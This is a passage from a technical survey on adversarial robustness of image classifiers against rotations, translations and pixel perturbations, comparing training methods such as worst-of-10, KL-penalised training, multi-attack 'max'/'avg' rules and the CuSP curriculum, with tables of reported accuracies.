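Croce and Hein did not test the jointly trained networks. The one-step versions combine the same components that failed in the Bilateral method, and their FGSM scores look suspicious even without AutoAttack results. Their accuracies under attack are best treated as loose upper bounds, so they do not show that one-step joint training beats PGD training. The same applies to the jointly trained networks on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which also used one-step training. These doubts do not extend to the clean accuracies.

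The multi-step pixel result is the most reliable. Its 44.9% under PGD-20 is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported and to their released network's 44.04% under AutoAttack. The multi-step spatial network's advantage against warps is also credible, because it leads the pixel-trained network by 25.2 points and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* found a similar pattern with stAdv. The 70.8% itself is less certain, because it was measured with a longer run of the attack used in training.

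The loss of clean accuracy from multi-step joint training is well measured, and joint training plausibly defends against warps better than pixel training does. The 5.5-point lead under PGD-20 is not yet good evidence that training on warps helps against pixel attacks. Testing that would require running AutoAttack and training a second network with PGD, using the same targets and smoothed labels.

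## Training on worst-case rotations and translations

Flow attacks choose a separate displacement for every pixel, whereas rotating and shifting the whole image takes only three numbers and can happen by accident when a camera is slightly tilted. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much these changes reduce accuracy and trained networks to resist them.

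### The attack and three ways to search for it

The attack turns the image by an angle θ around its centre, then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They use bilinear interpolation to compute values that fall between pixels, and fill the empty space at the borders with black. A 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 pixels from the centre, by about 8 pixels, whereas Zhang and Wang's flow attack could move it by at most 0.3 pixels.

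They searched for harmful transformations in three ways:

- Gradient search starts from a random transformation and takes 200 PGD steps on the three parameters, each 1% of the parameter's range.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- Grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all.

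The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. For comparison, it includes a single random transformation with no search.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

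On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random rotation and translation. Trying ten random ones lowered it far more, although this takes only ten forward passes and no access to the network's parameters. A gradient-based test would have put the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 62.69%, but the grid search showed that it is at most 2.80%.

The grid can miss harmful transformations too, because its angles are 2 degrees apart and its shifts 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) compared it with a grid of 7,500 transformations. The larger grid lowered the measured accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-of-10 images only from 70.35% to 68.28%, so the smaller grid is a good approximation there.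 On ImageNet, the smaller grid's shifts are 12 pixels apart, so it may miss more.

### Why gradient search fails

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. They found many separate peaks, most of them low, so gradient ascent usually stops at a low one. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fooled a network often lay in groups with harmless angles between them. In the ℓ∞ ball, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found many peaks of similar height, so it mattered little which one PGD reached.

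The number of parameters helps explain the difference. Let hᵢ again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the displacement of pixel i, and let rᵢ be the displacement of that pixel when the image turns by one degree. For a small movement, the loss rises at these rates:

$$\text{flow field: }\ \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{rotation: }\ \Big|\sum_i h_i\cdot r_i\Big|$$

A flow attack moves every pixel in its own most harmful direction, so on CIFAR-10 the effects of all 1,024 pixels on the loss add up. A rotation fixes the directions in advance, so moving some pixels raises the loss while moving others lowers it, and much of the effect cancels, as it does with random noise. Small rotations are therefore seldom very harmful. Large rotations can be, but the gradient at the starting angle poorly predicts the loss 20 degrees away. The flow attack also searches a much smaller neighbourhood,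 so its advantage may come from the shorter distances as well as the larger number of parameters.

Gradient search fails worse on some networks than on others. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with ℓ∞ PGD, it lowered accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 58.33% for one random transformation. PGD training may smooth the loss enough to make its gradients more useful here, but worst-of-10 still lowered accuracy further, to 19.38%. Gradient search also had very limited success in *Beyond Lp Norms*, where Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tried it on 24 transformations that included blurring, fog and changes of perspective.

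### Training on the worst of ten

Running the full grid on every training image would make training hundreds of times slower, so Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 instead. Each time an image is used, the training program draws ten random transformations, computes the loss on each, and updates the network on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary training takes one of each. They estimate that training takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training needs more computation, with 16 passes compared to 11 for worst-of-10.

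They compared it with random augmentation, which trains on one random transformation of each image, and with PGD training on ℓ∞ changes.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ PGD | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
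| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ PGD | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Random augmentation accounts for most of the gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and choosing the worst of ten transformations adds another 10 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, nearly all the gain comes from choosing the worst transformation. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and did not fall on ImageNet.

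PGD training on pixel changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. It raised grid accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it substantially on MNIST. Most of the extra damage on MNIST came from shifts. With only shifts in the grid, the PGD-trained network scored 34.13% and the standard network 89.80%, but with only rotations the two scored about the same. PGD training had helped considerably against Zhang and Wang's flow attack, but many of that attack's sub-pixel warps change pixel values by less than the ℓ∞ budget, whereas a 30-degree rotation usually changes them by far more.

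The ten-point loss of clean accuracy from random augmentation on ImageNet is hard to explain. That network was more accurate on randomly transformed images than on unaltered ones, as were both trained CIFAR-10 networks. Interpolation had blurred nearly all their training images, and many had black borders, so sharp, complete photographs may have been slightly outside the range of images the networks had learned to classify. But the worst-of-10 network on ImageNet trained on the same kind of image and lost no clean accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues report one accuracy per setting, with no spread across training runs, so the size of this loss needs confirmation.

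Sehwag and colleagues dispute that training on the worst of ten transformations is worth the extra computation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on one random transformation per image gave about the same clean and robust accuracy. However, they tested with the worst of 50 random transformations, which is a weaker attack than the full grid, and a model with ten classes has fewer incorrect classes to predict. Both factors may have hidden a difference, since Yang and colleagues also found a gap of about 13 points between the two methods on CIFAR-10.

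Sehwag and colleagues' results on the full ImageNet also look better for random augmentation, with an average gain of 27.8 points against geometric transformations. Part of the disagreement with Engstrom and colleagues comes from the baselines. Sehwag and colleagues' baseline had no augmentation, whereas standard ImageNet training already includes random crops. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a network without crops, which scored 16.52% on the grid. Random augmentation gained 16 points over that network, compared with 1.5 over the standard one.

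### Borders and voting

A rotation also pushes part of the image out of view, which could explain some of the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues padded each image with enough black space to keep all its content in view and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid still lowered the accuracy of standard networks to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so lost content is not the main cause.

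The type of border affects what a network learns. A CIFAR-10 network trained with random augmentation and black borders scored 59.87% on the grid with black borders but 40.55% when mirrored image content filled the gaps. Alternating the two borders during training gave 56.95% with black borders and 52.60% with mirrored ones. Some of the robustness in the table above is therefore probably specific to black borders, though Engstrom and colleagues do not report this check for worst-of-10 training.

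They also tried voting, which applies several random transformations to each test image and returns the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training on a slightly larger range of transformations (40 degrees and 4 pixels), voting raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.15% to 81.52% and clean accuracy from 91.00% to 93.40%. On ImageNet, voting raised the worst-of-10 network's grid accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Classifying an image with voting takes several times as long.

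### Penalising changes in the prediction

Worst-of-10 training asks for the correct label on the transformed image. Yang and colleagues also ask the network to give similar probabilities before and after the transformation. They add a penalty to the loss:

$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\sum_k p_k(x')\,\log\frac{p_k(x')}{p_k(x)}$$

where x′ is the transformed image, pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the rotated image. Both predictions are right, but the penalty is 0.31 (before weighting), because the rotation has shifted the network's confidence. TRADES uses the same kind of penalty for pixel attacks.

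Yang and colleagues trained 32-layer residual networks five times per setting and tested them on the same 775-point grid. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then grid accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48 / 18.85 | 92.11 / 9.52 |
| Random augmentation | 93.97 / 82.60 | 89.93 / 58.29 |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.03 / 90.35 | 91.76 / 71.17 |
| Worst-of-10 plus unaltered images | 96.56 / 88.83 | 93.44 / 68.14 |
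| Worst-of-10 with KL penalty | 96.13 / 92.71 | 90.41 / 77.47 |
| Unaltered images, KL penalty on one random transformation | 96.16 / 90.69 | 89.33 / 73.50 |

The penalty removed between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining errors on the grid. The method in the last row may matter more in practice, because it beats plain worst-of-10 training on grid accuracy without searching for the worst transformation. Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates the penalised methods' results, but these methods beat the unpenalised ones over a wide range of λ.

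A more thorough search during training added little. Drawing 20 transformations instead of 10 raised the CIFAR-10 grid accuracy of one penalised method from 77.34% to 77.52%, and that of another from 75.90% to 76.78%. Engstrom and colleagues had expected better searches to improve training further.

Gradient search is a weak attack, but it worked well in training. Yang and colleagues took five gradient steps from a random transformation and trained on the result. Without a penalty, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.74%, close to worst-of-10 training and 11 points above random augmentation. With a variant of the KL penalty, it reached 78.93%, higher than any result in the table. The step size was 0.3 degrees. If every step had that length, the search could rotate an image by at most 1.5 degrees from its random start. Perhaps the random starts cover the whole range over many epochs, while the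 gradient steps make the network robust to small changes around each one.

This weakens an earlier explanation. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) had fine-tuned networks on the small fooling transformations found by its own gradient-based search, which made them more resistant. Engstrom and colleagues judged this method less effective than worst-of-10 training and attributed the difference to the weakness of gradient search. If gradient search can train a network about as well, the difference may have another cause, such as fine-tuning an existing network instead of training a new one.

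Yang and colleagues also tested a network whose filters come in copies turned by 90 degrees, so that its internal features turn with the image. This built-in symmetry does not cover a turn of 20 degrees, and the network scored only 16.85% on the CIFAR-10 grid with standard augmentation. Random rotations in training raised this to 71.64%, slightly below the score of an ordinary network trained with the KL penalty on one random transformation.

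### Why clean accuracy need not fall

PGD training on pixel changes costs clean accuracy even in the best current networks. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, spatial robustness has no such cost. They assume that images fall into separate sets, each containing slightly turned and shifted versions of one picture, and that the correct label does not depend on which version the network sees. The argument then runs as follows:

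1. The worst-case loss on a set depends on the version with the worst prediction. Giving every version the same, best overall prediction can't make it higher, so the most robust classifier treats all versions alike.
2. For a classifier that does this, every version is equally bad, and the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss.
3. The label is the same for every version, so treating them alike costs nothing on ordinary images either. The most robust classifier therefore also has the lowest ordinary loss.

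The argument does not apply to ℓ∞ balls. Each image is the centre of its own ball and the balls overlap, so images do not fall into separate sets on which the prediction can stay constant.

Real rotation attacks do not quite meet the conditions either. The attack rotates each image by up to 30 degrees from its original angle, so an upright image can reach 30 degrees and one already tilted by 20 can reach 50. These ranges overlap, and a chain of such rotations can turn a 6 into a 9. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any classifier of this kind. It shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, but a network trained on 50,000 images may still face it.

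The experiments mostly support it. On SVHN, whose house numbers already appear at various angles, worst-of-10 training raised clean accuracy with and without the penalty. On CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points, and adding the KL penalty lowered it by another 1.4. But when Yang and colleagues also trained on the unaltered images, clean accuracy rose to 93.44%, above standard training, and grid accuracy was still 68.14%. This also supports the idea that ordinary images differ slightly from what a network has learned to classify if it was trained only on transformed ones. On CIFAR-100 the same mixture raised clean accuracy from 70.23% to 73.03%.

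### Modern networks

Larger and newer networks remain vulnerable to rotations when they are not trained to resist them. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 18 released ImageNet classifiers against rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% changes in scale. Their search, which uses no gradients, divides the range of transformations into boxes, tests the centre of each, and keeps subdividing the boxes most likely to contain a worse case. ViT, BEiT and Swin are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

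| Network | Unaltered | Worst transformation found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| ViT | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Large ViT | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% |

The results only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that networks with more parameters are more robust. The large transformers beat their smaller versions, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50 despite having more than twice as many parameters, and Swin did much worse than either ResNet. Differences in training data and method could explain much of the pattern. An adversarially trained Inception v3 scored 30.6%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version, which again suggests that standard adversarial training does little against rotations.

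Some recent transformers are designed to resist shifts. The model in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) never changed its prediction in a search over shifts of up to 15 pixels. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests more realistic shifts, in which part of the scene leaves the frame or the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, and reports higher worst-case accuracy than ViT, Swin and two other transformers. Neither result covers rotations, which lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' standard networks more than shifts did. It is also unclear how much worst-of-10 training would help a modern transformer, because Wang and colleagues tested existing models without retraining them.

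## Training on pixel and spatial attacks together

Training on rotations makes a network resist rotations, and training on PGD makes it resist small pixel changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one network can resist both. They proved a limit for an artificial classification task, then measured the trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

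### A task on which the two goals conflict

The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each "image" is a grid of numbers with one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(y,\,1/\alpha^2),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Here N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and α is a constant. For α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. Each weak feature averages only +0.14 or −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right 56% of the time. The sign of the sum of all 200 weak features is also right about 98% of the time, so either the strong feature or the weak features together are enough to classify unaltered images.

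The pixel attack can change every number by up to 2η, which is 0.28. This shifts each weak feature's average from 0.14 towards the correct class to 0.14 towards the wrong one, and the accuracy of their sum falls to about 2%. The attack only lowers the strong feature's average from 1 to 0.72, and its sign is still right 92% of the time. A classifier that resists the pixel attack therefore has to rely on the strong feature.

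Tramèr and Boneh model a rotation or shift as a swap that moves the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so moving them makes no difference. A classifier that looks for the strong feature in its usual place may find a weak one there. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the other 152 weak features. This gives the right class about 96% of the time, but the pixel attack reverses those features.

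The theorem states that no classifier f, however complicated, escapes this conflict by much. If R∞ is its error rate under the pixel attack and R_RT its error rate under the spatial attack, then

$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_{RT}(f)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

The last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N, so with many positions the average error approaches that of guessing. For N = 49 and α = 2, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the average error is at least about 42.5%, although using a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error under that attack below 10%.

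The proof makes images from opposite classes look alike:

1. The pixel attack takes an image of class +1 and reverses its weak features. The strong feature now indicates +1 and the weak ones −1.
2. The spatial attack takes an image of class −1 and hides its strong feature among N positions. One unusual value is hard to detect there, because the random variation in the sum of N values grows as √N.
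3. The image now looks almost the same as if its strong feature had indicated +1. The attacker can therefore choose another swap that puts a value typical of a +1 strong feature in the usual place.
4. Both altered images now have a strong feature for +1 and weak features for −1. A classifier has to give them nearly the same distribution of labels, so whatever it gains on one class it loses on the other.

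This doesn't prove that the same conflict exists for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and only suggest that current networks may rely on superficial patterns with similar properties. In their distribution, a shift hides the strong feature because that feature is a single number among many interchangeable ones, whereas an object in a photograph keeps its shape when it moves. The conflict also depends on the size of the pixel budget. With a budget of η/2 instead of 2η, the classifier that ignores the 49 positions would still be right about 81% of the time under the pixel attack.

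### The "max" and "avg" rules

To train a real network on several attacks, Tramèr and Boneh run every attack on every training image. If A₁, …, Aₙ are the attacks and Aₖ(x) is the image that attack k produces, their two rules use these losses:

$$L_{max}=\max_k L(\theta,A_k(x),y),\qquad L_{avg}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n L(\theta,A_k(x),y)$$

If an image has a loss of 0.2 after PGD and 1.4 after a rotation, the "max" rule trains only on the rotated version, while the "avg" rule trains on both, with an average loss of 0.8. The "max" rule is meant to improve union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack, while "avg" is meant to improve the average of the accuracies under each attack. Under both rules, the computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to their number.

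For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained Mądry and colleagues' wide residual network with ten-step PGD at 4/255, half the usual budget. For the spatial attack, they used worst-of-10 training with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On MNIST, the pixel budget was 0.3. They tested on 1,000 images per dataset. The pixel attack used PGD with 100 steps and many restarts, and the spatial attack used a full grid of rotations and shifts. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

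| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Pixel | Spatial | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | 95.7 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel (ℓ∞) | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Spatial | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | "Avg" | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | "Max" | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| MNIST | Unaltered images | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Pixel (ℓ∞) | 99.1 | 91.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
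| MNIST | Spatial | 99.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | "Avg" | 99.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| MNIST | "Max" | 98.9 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 83.8 |

Training on both attacks gives much higher union accuracy than training on one, which gives almost none. If there were no trade-off, a single network could match each specialised network under the attack it was trained on, and its union accuracy could reach the lower of their two scores, which is 71.0% on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on MNIST. The "max" rule falls short of these by 5.3 and 7.6 points. With 1,000 test images, a single accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the shortfall is probably real, but the half-point difference between "max" and "avg" could be chance.

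This conflict is much milder than the one in the theorem. The "max" network's average error under the two CIFAR-10 attacks was 27.6%, far below the 42.5% minimum in the artificial task. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher than with pixel training alone.

The two attacks tend to cause errors on the same images. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 30.4% of images under the pixel attack and 24.8% under the spatial one. The union accuracy implies that it misclassified 20.9% under both, compared with about 7.5% if the errors were independent. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

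The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty lay in generalising to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training images because they failed to learn features that survive both attacks. They also point out that the networks did not learn a simple rule that would have given a higher average accuracy. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black borders, so a program could send images with borders to the spatially trained network and the rest to the pixel-trained one. Its average accuracy would be about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the "avg" network.

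Combining several pixel norms on MNIST worked much worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). Networks trained on a single attack scored at least 71.8% under that attack, but the "max" network's union accuracy was 52.4%. Part of the cause was gradient masking. The network learned filters that respond to a pixel only when its value exceeds a threshold, which blocks small ℓ∞ changes to the black background. An ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has no information about which pixels to change. The network scored 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under an attack that uses no gradients. Multi-step training can therefore also produce masking, when the defence the network learns prevents PGD from finding some of the attacks included in training.

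### Attackers that mix both kinds of change

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who uses one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines both kinds, using a fraction β of the spatial limit and 1 − β of the pixel limit. At β = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and then change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

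Mixing pixel and spatial attacks reduced the "max" network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, mixing the two reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

A linear classifier shows why mixing two pixel norms helps an attacker so little. A change r to the input moves the classifier's score by w · r, where w is the vector of weights. If the best ℓ∞ change lowers the score by 3 and the best ℓ1 change lowers it by 2, half of each lowers it by 2.5. No mixture lowers the score more than the stronger change does alone. The same holds for a network that is close to linear within both budgets, and the small drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that the trained network was close to linear in this way.

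The damage from a spatial change need not be proportional to its size. For the artificial task, Tramèr and Boneh construct an image in which swapping the strong feature with its neighbour does as much harm as moving it anywhere else. In convenient units, the correct class leads by 1.1, and the full pixel attack and the best swap each lower the lead by 1, so neither succeeds alone. Swapping with the neighbour uses 2 of the 49 permitted positions, about 4% of the spatial budget, which leaves the attacker 96% of the pixel budget. Together the two changes lower the lead by 1.96, so the combined attack succeeds.

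Something similar can happen with a photograph. The loss rises and falls irregularly with the angle, so rotating the photograph by 10 degrees may raise the loss almost as much as the worst rotation up to 30 degrees. The attacker can then still use two-thirds of the pixel budget. Neither training rule includes such mixtures, whereas Zhang and Wang train on flow fields and pixel changes jointly.

### Larger rotations and a training curriculum

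Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations instead of worst-case ones and extended the range to 180 degrees in either direction. They measured how often a network's prediction stays the same after a random transformation, and how often it does under PGD.

As they trained networks on larger rotations, resistance to rotation improved and resistance to PGD fell. Training other networks with larger PGD budgets had the opposite effect. They found this pattern on four datasets, with both PGD and TRADES training, and in networks with built-in rotational symmetry. But the rotation-trained networks had no pixel training, and under PGD at 8/255 a CIFAR-10 network scored 0.05% without rotations in training and 0.00% with them. The loss of PGD resistance from rotation training is therefore visible only at much smaller budgets.

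Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial task, but it is weaker than Tramèr and Boneh's. Their strong feature indicates the right class with probability p, and rotation does not move it. A classifier that uses only this feature therefore has accuracy p under both rotations and small pixel changes. The theorem limits classifiers that do better than this. If p is 0.9, for example, a classifier with 95% accuracy under pixel attack could have at most 45% under rotation.

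Their remedy, CuSP, is a form of curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones:

1. Start with a limited range of rotations and a small pixel budget.
2. Rotate each training image at random within the range, run PGD on the rotated image, and train on the result.
3. Each time the learning rate drops, increase both the range and the budget.

In the preferred setting for CIFAR-10, the rotation range grows from 120 to 150 and then 180 degrees, and the pixel perturbation budget from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. Both increase when the learning rate drops, at epochs 75 and 90, so most of the training uses the smallest range and budget. The table gives accuracies for VGG16, an older convolutional network. "Rotated" means a random rotation of up to 180 degrees.

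| Training | Unaltered | PGD at 8/255 | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Random rotations | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| PGD, then random rotations | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Random rotations, then PGD | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| CuSP | 64.96% | 36.01% | 61.41% |
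| Random rotations, then CuSP | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

Training in two separate stages fails because the network loses the resistance it learned in the first stage. Running PGD on rotated images from the start preserves some resistance to both attacks. CuSP raises accuracy by 3.2 points under PGD, 10.4 points on clean images and 7.7 points on rotated images.

Kamath and colleagues also tested the parts of the curriculum separately. Growing only the pixel budget, with the full range of rotations throughout, raised accuracy on rotated images by 7.4 points but PGD accuracy by only 0.8. Growing only the range of rotations raised accuracy on rotated images by 1.9 points and PGD accuracy by 2.8. Most of the benefit for rotated images therefore came from using weaker pixel attacks early in training.

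CuSP reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Even after the initial training on rotations, the network scored 7.7 points lower than a PGD-trained network under PGD and 20.7 points lower than a rotation-trained network on rotated images. The rotation test is also easier to pass than a grid search.

### Choosing attacks and separating defences

Later work tries to reduce the overhead of training on many attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes two earlier methods that select among attack types. Stochastic adversarial training picks a type at random with fixed probabilities, while E-AT adjusts the probabilities during training to favour the types the network is weakest against. According to the paper, E-AT's overhead becomes large when there are many types. The paper instead uses bandit optimisation, a family of methods for choosing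 repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs.

Better selection does not remove a conflict inside the network. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) analyses this conflict for pixel attacks and colour changes. For a small budget, the damage from a pixel attack grows with the length of the loss gradient. The damage from a colour attack depends only on the gradient's component along the directions in which colours can change.

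Suppose an image has two values and a colour change affects only the first. To separate the classes, the network's gradient g must satisfy 0.6g₁ + 0.8g₂ ≥ 1. The shortest such gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with a length of 1. A network that ignores colour completely must have g₁ = 0, so its shortest gradient is (0, 1.25), which makes it 25% more sensitive to an ℓ2 pixel attack. This argument applies to small changes, so we can conclude little from it about a 30-degree rotation.

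On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues compared training methods under an improved ℓ∞ PGD and under ACE, an attack that shifts colours across the whole image. RAMP, a method for training on several pixel norms, scored 25.5% under PGD, the same as training on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under ACE. Another method, MNG, scored 4.7% under PGD and 30.3% under ACE. RAMP was designed for pixel norms, so its low score under ACE is less surprising than MNG's low score under PGD.

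TaFD uses separate parts of a network for different kinds of attack. It groups known attacks by the spatial frequencies they alter, since pixel noise is mostly fine detail while colour shifts are broad. A small classifier predicts which group an image belongs to and sends it through filters trained for that group. This resembles the border-detecting combination that Tramèr and Boneh proposed. TaFD scored 13.6% under PGD and 37.4% under ACE, a better balance than either rival, but its pixel robustness was still about half that of ordinary pixel training.

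stAdv also had a distinct frequency pattern in their analysis, so the method might extend to warps. Mixed attacks would be a demanding test of it, because an image with both kinds of change does not fit neatly into one group.

### Conflict, independence and partial help

Some researchers have concluded that pixel and spatial robustness conflict, others that they are unrelated, and others that one helps the other. Much of this disagreement comes from testing different spatial changes. The table shows how training a network on PGD pixel changes instead of unaltered images affects its accuracy under a spatial attack.

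| Spatial change | Unaltered training | PGD training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow field, up to 0.3 pixels, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 45.6% | Zhang and Wang |
| Worst rotation and shift, CIFAR-10 | 5.9% | 8.9% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| Random rotation up to 180°, CIFAR-10 | 33.99% | 33.07% | Kamath and colleagues |
| Worst rotation and shift, MNIST | 26.02% | 1.20% | Engstrom and colleagues |

PGD training helps most against small warps, many of which stay within the pixel budget, and makes little difference against large rotations of CIFAR-10 images. It does the clearest harm on MNIST, but Tramèr and Boneh could not have detected that harm there because their undefended network already had 0.0% accuracy under the spatial attack.

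Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a dataset of larger photographs. The networks' accuracy under flow attacks rose with the number of steps, while their accuracy under rotations and shifts tended to fall. They measured accuracy only on images that each network classified correctly before the attack, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the decline.

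They attribute this to differences in which pixels the networks rely on. Maps of the pixels that most affect the prediction showed that PGD-trained and flow-trained networks relied mainly on the outlines of objects, whereas rotation-trained networks used pixels spread more widely over the image. This is consistent with the distortions from flow attacks being concentrated at edges, but it does not establish that the difference in pixel use causes the difference in robustness.

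The decline under rotation may also be partly an artefact of the search method. Sun and colleagues searched for rotations with gradient steps, and in Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests this method worked better on a PGD-trained network than on a standard one. The rise under flow attacks is more credible because Zhang and Wang found the same effect.

Wang and Horne (2020) make the case for independence in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*. They used a version of CIFAR-10 that other researchers had altered so that only features useful to an adversarially trained network still indicated the label. Ordinary training on these images gives some resistance to PGD. If the same features also survived rotation, this training should give some resistance to rotations too.

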